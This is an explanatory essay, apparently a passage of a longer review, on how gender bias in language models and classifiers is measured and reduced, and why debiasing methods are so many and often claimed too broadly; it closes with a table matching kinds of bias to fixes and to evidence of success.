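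Raising every woman's score by the same amount would not fix a bias that combines age and gender, because it would help a woman of 25 as much as one of 60. Gender swapping might do better, since the swapped copy of a sentence about a 60-year-old male executive describes a 60-year-old female executive. Guilbeault told Stanford that companies mostly rely on filters that block stereotyped output, which can miss this kind of bias. A résumé for a 35-year-old woman contains nothing offensive, and the bias appears only when someone compares thousands of résumés.

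Race and gender can combine in the same way, as when commercial face analysis programs made most of their errors on darker-skinned women.

### The case for a narrow test

Researchers have practical reasons to compare only men and women, and to work in English. The tests already exist, and using them lets researchers compare a new method with older ones. Devinney and colleagues quote a paper that assumes two genders "to be compatible with existing datasets". Comparing women with men is also the right way to test whether a recruiter's model penalizes women.

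Smaller groups need more data as well. If an auditor divided 3,000 résumés equally among two genders, three age groups and five races, each of the 30 groups would have only 100, so chance would affect its average score more. The auditor would also have 435 pairs of groups to compare. At the usual 5% threshold, about 22 of those pairs would look significantly different even if the model had no bias.

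Adding a single "non-binary" category can also cause problems. Dev and colleagues report that non-binary people can find it harmful to be treated as one third gender, because "non-binary" covers many different identities.

These reasons are strongest for training data, since nobody can quickly produce millions of natural sentences that use "xe". They are weaker for audits with invented applicants, where another group is easy to add. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) added applicants who used "they/them" to an ordinary hiring test. The models tended to rate these applicants as the most qualified, but showed no consistent preference between them and men when deciding whom to hire. A test with only men and women would have found the models' preference for women but missed this mismatch between ratings and decisions.

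## Why are the proposed methods so many and so broad?

Debiasing methods range from swapping words in training text to adjusting bids for ads. Many researchers also claim to reduce "gender bias" in general after testing only one narrow form of it. The variety of methods is partly a sensible response to many different faults. But it also persists because researchers often don't say which fault they want to fix, and often don't compare their method with others.

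### How many methods there are

*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reviews 341 publications on reducing bias of every kind, not only gender, in classifiers that use tables of data about people. Of these, 212 changed the training process, 123 changed the training data and 56 changed a trained model or its output, with some doing more than one. Hort and colleagues sorted the methods into 13 categories and found 109 different measures of fairness.

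*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) also lists 13 types of method, though not the same ones. Language models write text, so researchers can change how a model picks its next word or rewrite the text afterwards, which they can't do with a classifier.

The field has grown quickly. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) reviewed 304 papers. It counted 83 papers on gender bias in the main group of language technology conferences in 2019 and 107 in 2020. GeBNLP, a yearly workshop on the subject, received 58 submissions in 2025, up from 36 the year before (GeBNLP, 2025).

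### Broad claims from narrow tests

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on "bias" of all kinds in language technology and compared the reasons researchers gave for their work with what they measured or fixed. Thirty papers gave the unfair allocation of things like jobs or credit as a reason, but only four offered a way to measure or reduce it. Most of the techniques dealt with stereotypes and other faults in how models portray or process groups of people.

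One of their examples is a 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who warned that sexist word vectors could bring bias into real-world systems but tested only the vectors.

The gap has not closed since. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023), in *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, examined 90 bias tests that give a language model a prompt or a sentence to complete. In 68% of them, researchers tested only the general model, not any particular use of it. In 22%, researchers did not make clear how a good model should behave. For example, one researcher may want a model to link nurses with women as strongly as employment figures do, while another may want no link at all. Many researchers build the second aim into a test without saying so.

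*Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers from ten years of leading conferences. In 155 of them, the researchers never defined bias in words. They gave examples in 61 of those papers and relied on mathematics in the other 94. A formula can make clear what someone measured, but it doesn't explain why a high score is bad, or for whom.

Gender was a subject of 151 of the 189 papers, and 37 were specifically about gender and occupations. Some researchers chose gender because labelled data were easy to get, and suggested that their results would apply to other kinds of bias. That assumption is risky because a fix for one bias can strengthen another.

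Researchers often admit how narrow their tests are. Of the 138 papers in this collection that treated gender as binary, 114 acknowledged it as a limitation. Some of the overstatement also comes from word choice. Gallegos and colleagues call a model "debiased" if someone has applied a debiasing method to it, whether or not the method worked. Someone who reads only a title or abstract could easily think the bias is gone.

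### Different faults, different places to fix them

The simplest explanation for the variety is that "gender bias" covers many faults. Gallegos and colleagues list nine kinds of harm that a language model can do to a group, including insults, stereotypes, worse performance and direct discrimination. A single hiring test can reveal two faults that need different corrections. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, most models rated women as more qualified than men but recommended lower pay for them. Lowering women's ratings to match men's would not raise the pay recommended for women.

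This can't be the whole explanation, though. The publications that Hort and colleagues collected all deal with classifiers that use tabular data. That is a much narrower problem than everything people call gender bias, yet researchers still produced 13 categories of method for it.

Another explanation is that engineers can change a model at many points, and new ways of using models add more. In *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration* (2026), a program sends each question to a group of language models, an approach that isn't possible with a single classifier. Having the models debate gave the lowest bias, while a committee with a coordinator gave a better balance between reducing bias and limiting computation.

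Not everyone can intervene at every point. An employer that rents a closed chatbot can change only its instructions and what happens to its answers, so researchers have a good reason to develop methods like FaIRMaker, which writes a new instruction for each question. But closed chatbots can't explain most of the variety, because Hort and colleagues finished collecting papers in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most of the methods they found required control over training.

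### Conflicting aims and convenient measures

Some methods differ because their designers have different aims. The main rules for fair classifiers conflict, and Gallegos and colleagues list five aims for language models that can also conflict. One is that a neutral word such as "nurse" should be equally likely after a mention of a woman or a man. Another is that the word should be as likely after each mention as it is in a reference text. If "nurse" is nine times as likely after a mention of a woman as after a mention of a man in that text, no model can achieve both aims. Gallegos and colleagues conclude that no single definition of fairness suits every use.

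Conflicting aims could justify a handful of measures, but hardly 109. Some of them are different ways of writing the same comparison. If an employer selects 50% of men and 38% of women, one researcher may report demographic parity as a difference of 12 percentage points and another as a ratio of 0.76.

With so many measures available, researchers can also choose or invent one on which their method does well. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) introduces a measure called MALoR, which uses the probabilities a model gives to words that could fill a gap. To reduce bias, the paper trains models further on gender-swapped text. For BERT, the bias score for "he" and "she" fell from 1.27 to 0.08, and the paper concludes that the approach "effectively reduces gender bias". But balancing "he" and "she" in the training text is very likely to balance their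 probabilities too. The result shows that the training worked as intended, but it is little evidence of how the model would treat a woman's résumé.

A weak comparison can make a method look better than it is, even when researchers act in good faith. Hort and colleagues found that 254 of 308 publications compared a new method with the original, untreated model, which is the easiest baseline to beat. The share of methods not compared with any other debiasing method was 44% for those that change the training data, 36% for those that change the training process, and 31% for those that change a finished model or its output.

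Some recent papers make broader comparisons. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026), for example, compares its method with several kinds of rival methods on several tests. Scores from different tests aren't comparable, so it also reports each method's average rank. A rank shows which method did best, but not whether the improvement was large enough to matter.

Researchers may also have more to gain from proposing a new method than from carefully testing an old one. Of the 189 papers in Ghosh and Wilson's collection, 163 offered a new method or benchmark, but only 20 included advice on putting the findings into practice. The share offering something new is probably inflated, because Ghosh and Wilson selected papers partly on whether they produced or improved a system. That criterion less easily explains why so few papers gave practical advice.

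### Separate communities and new kinds of models

Stańczak and Augenstein describe research on gender bias as "fractured across communities", with many papers that ignore parallel work. Counts by Hort and colleagues support this. Of 184 publications with methods that change how a model is trained, 108 compared them with other methods of that kind, but only 56 compared them with methods that change the data and 51 with methods that change a finished model or its output. An employer choosing between the three approaches would find few direct comparisons.

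Researchers also hold separate workshops. GITT's *4th International Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies* (2026) covers translation, and Shekhar (2026), in *CfP*, announced a workshop on bias in language models that handle speech. Separate workshops are weak evidence that researchers ignore each other's work, because translation has problems that hiring tools don't, such as adjectives that must agree with a person's gender.

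Researchers also develop new methods when new kinds of models appear. In the survey by Blodgett and colleagues, 54 of the 146 papers dealt with word vectors or similar representations, which companies now seldom use on their own. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which studies bias in programs written by language models, cites earlier evidence that debiasing a model during its general training doesn't reliably reduce bias on later tasks as a reason to look for fixes outside the model.

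But some of the apparent variety is the same few ideas adapted to different models. Researchers first removed a gender direction from word vectors, then from representations of whole sentences, and later from the activations of language models reading résumés. They have also kept using gender swapping as models have changed.

The many faults and the many places to intervene best explain why there are several kinds of method. Weak comparisons between methods seem to better explain why there are so many of each kind, because they do little to eliminate the worse ones. Of the 341 methods that Hort and colleagues collected, only 137 had been used as a comparison in another publication. Many of the rest were new, so this figure overstates how often researchers neglect existing methods.

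### Matching the fix to the fault

A method is easier to judge when its designers say which fault it should fix and what result would count as success. The table gives some common examples.

| Fault | Where to intervene | Typical method | What would show success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A face analysis program makes more errors on darker-skinned women | Training data | Collect more pictures of them | Similar error rates for each combination of skin tone and gender |
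| A coreference program assumes that a doctor is "he" | Training data | Swap gendered words | Equal accuracy whether or not the answer fits the stereotype |
| Past raters marked women down | Labels in the training data | Correct or replace the ratings | Equal error rates, judged by evidence that doesn't come from the same raters |
| A woman's name changes a résumé's score | Internal representation or instructions | Edit the activations, or tell the model to ignore gender | No consistent gap in a name-swap audit of each job, using the employer's own prompt |
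| A job ad for mechanics reaches mostly men | Decisions | Adjust the bids for the ad | The people who see the ad match the audience the advertiser chose |
| A chatbot gives women and men different advice | Later training | Train on preferred answers | Similar advice under different names, including on subjects absent from the training |
| An image generator draws only male surgeons | Instructions | Add a gender to requests that leave it open | The intended share of women, with no change to requests that specify a gender |
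| A translation program turns a neutral pronoun into "he" | Output | Show both versions | Two correct translations whenever the original leaves gender open |

StereoSet doesn't directly measure any of these faults. A better score might accompany improvement in some of them, but someone would have to check.

The general claim in the 2026 paper by Lan and colleagues becomes much narrower when restated this way. They conclude that across six benchmarks and three model families, their method "reduces gender bias while maintaining competitive general capability". Only three of the benchmarks measure bias; the other three test science, arithmetic and common sense. The models are small, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters.

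The method stores descriptions of known stereotypes and turns on a small add-on when a question resembles one of them. It brought all three models' bias scores closer to the ideal on the gender items in BBQ, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. On StereoSet, the stereotype score fell by 3.1 points for Phi-4-mini and 2.6 for Llama 3.1, but by only 0.5 for Qwen3. Qwen3's published scores are consistent with a test of 191 items, so its improvement probably came from a single item.

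The models kept most of their general ability partly because the add-on was usually off. For Phi-4-mini, it turned on for about 1% of the science and arithmetic questions and 9% of the common-sense ones. When Lan and colleagues left it on all the time, the model's scores fell 3 to 8 points below the original's. Turning the add-on off when it isn't needed is a sensible design, but it means these tests mostly measured the untreated model.

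Their evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that the method slightly to moderately reduced certain stereotyped answers and preferences in three small models, on English test items about women and men, with little loss on unrelated questions. Lan and colleagues mention hiring as a reason for their work but report no systematic test of it. An ordinary résumé with a woman's name might not resemble a stored stereotype closely enough to activate the add-on.

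Although this is one of the more careful papers, its claim is much broader than its tests. Lan and colleagues used several kinds of test, compared their method with five others, and stated that they had not tested non-binary identities or other social traits.

### Is the variety a strength or a symptom?

One view is that the variety is the right response to a problem with many parts. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), an early review, already called gender bias "a complex and compound issue" that appears in several parts of a system. On this view, nobody should expect the same fix to work for face analysis and translation, and practitioners need a guide to the options. Gallegos and colleagues therefore organise measures and methods partly by how much access a person has to the model, so that people can find ones they can use.

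Blodgett and colleagues are more critical. They argue that researchers often haven't worked out what they are trying to fix, and that many techniques fit their stated purpose badly as a result. They recommend that researchers:

- draw on work outside computer science about how language supports social hierarchies, and treat stereotypes as harmful in themselves
- state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why
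- learn from the people whom the systems affect, and question who holds power over the technology

The first recommendation would fix many overstated claims without new experiments. If stereotyped text is harmful in itself, a researcher who reduces it doesn't need to suggest that the work will also make hiring fairer.

Trying to state the harm can also show that there is none. Ghosh and Wilson imagine a model that offers flu shots to older adults before younger ones. It treats the groups differently for a good medical reason, so removing the difference would hurt people.

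The GeBNLP workshop has tried to put the second recommendation into practice. In 2020 it began requiring a "bias statement" in every paper, which reviewers with a background in the humanities or social sciences checked. In *How to Write a Bias Statement*, the organisers, Hardmeier, Costa-jussà and colleagues (2020), report that authors welcomed this and that several got useful suggestions. They don't report whether it led to better experiments. GeBNLP's *Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2025) still required the statement. Basta's *Call for Papers* (2026), the first announcement of the next workshop, doesn't mention it, and mentions defining shared standards for tasks and measures instead.

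The advice has had less effect elsewhere. Ghosh and Wilson note that the paper by Blodgett and colleagues had received more than 1,400 citations in under five years, but in their own collection they found only three later papers that explicitly referred to its advice when defining bias.

Shared standards, which Stańczak and Augenstein also want, would make it easier to compare methods. But a standard test can repeat the original mistake if researchers use it for every kind of bias. *BiAxisBias* (2026) warns that convenient measures may replace a concept that nobody has properly defined. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) suggests checking a measure by deliberately making a model more biased and seeing whether the score rises. This would catch some bad measures, but a measure could pass and still be of little use for judging bias in hiring.

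The two views conflict less than they seem to. Different faults do need different methods, but this justifies the variety only when researchers say which fault they mean. They might write, for example, that a model scores female electricians lower than equally qualified men, so the women get fewer interviews. To show that they had fixed this fault, they would need to audit the model's scores for electricians, and StereoSet results would not be proof. They could still test gender swapping, an edit to the activations and a new instruction on the same résumés, and drop the ones that don't work.
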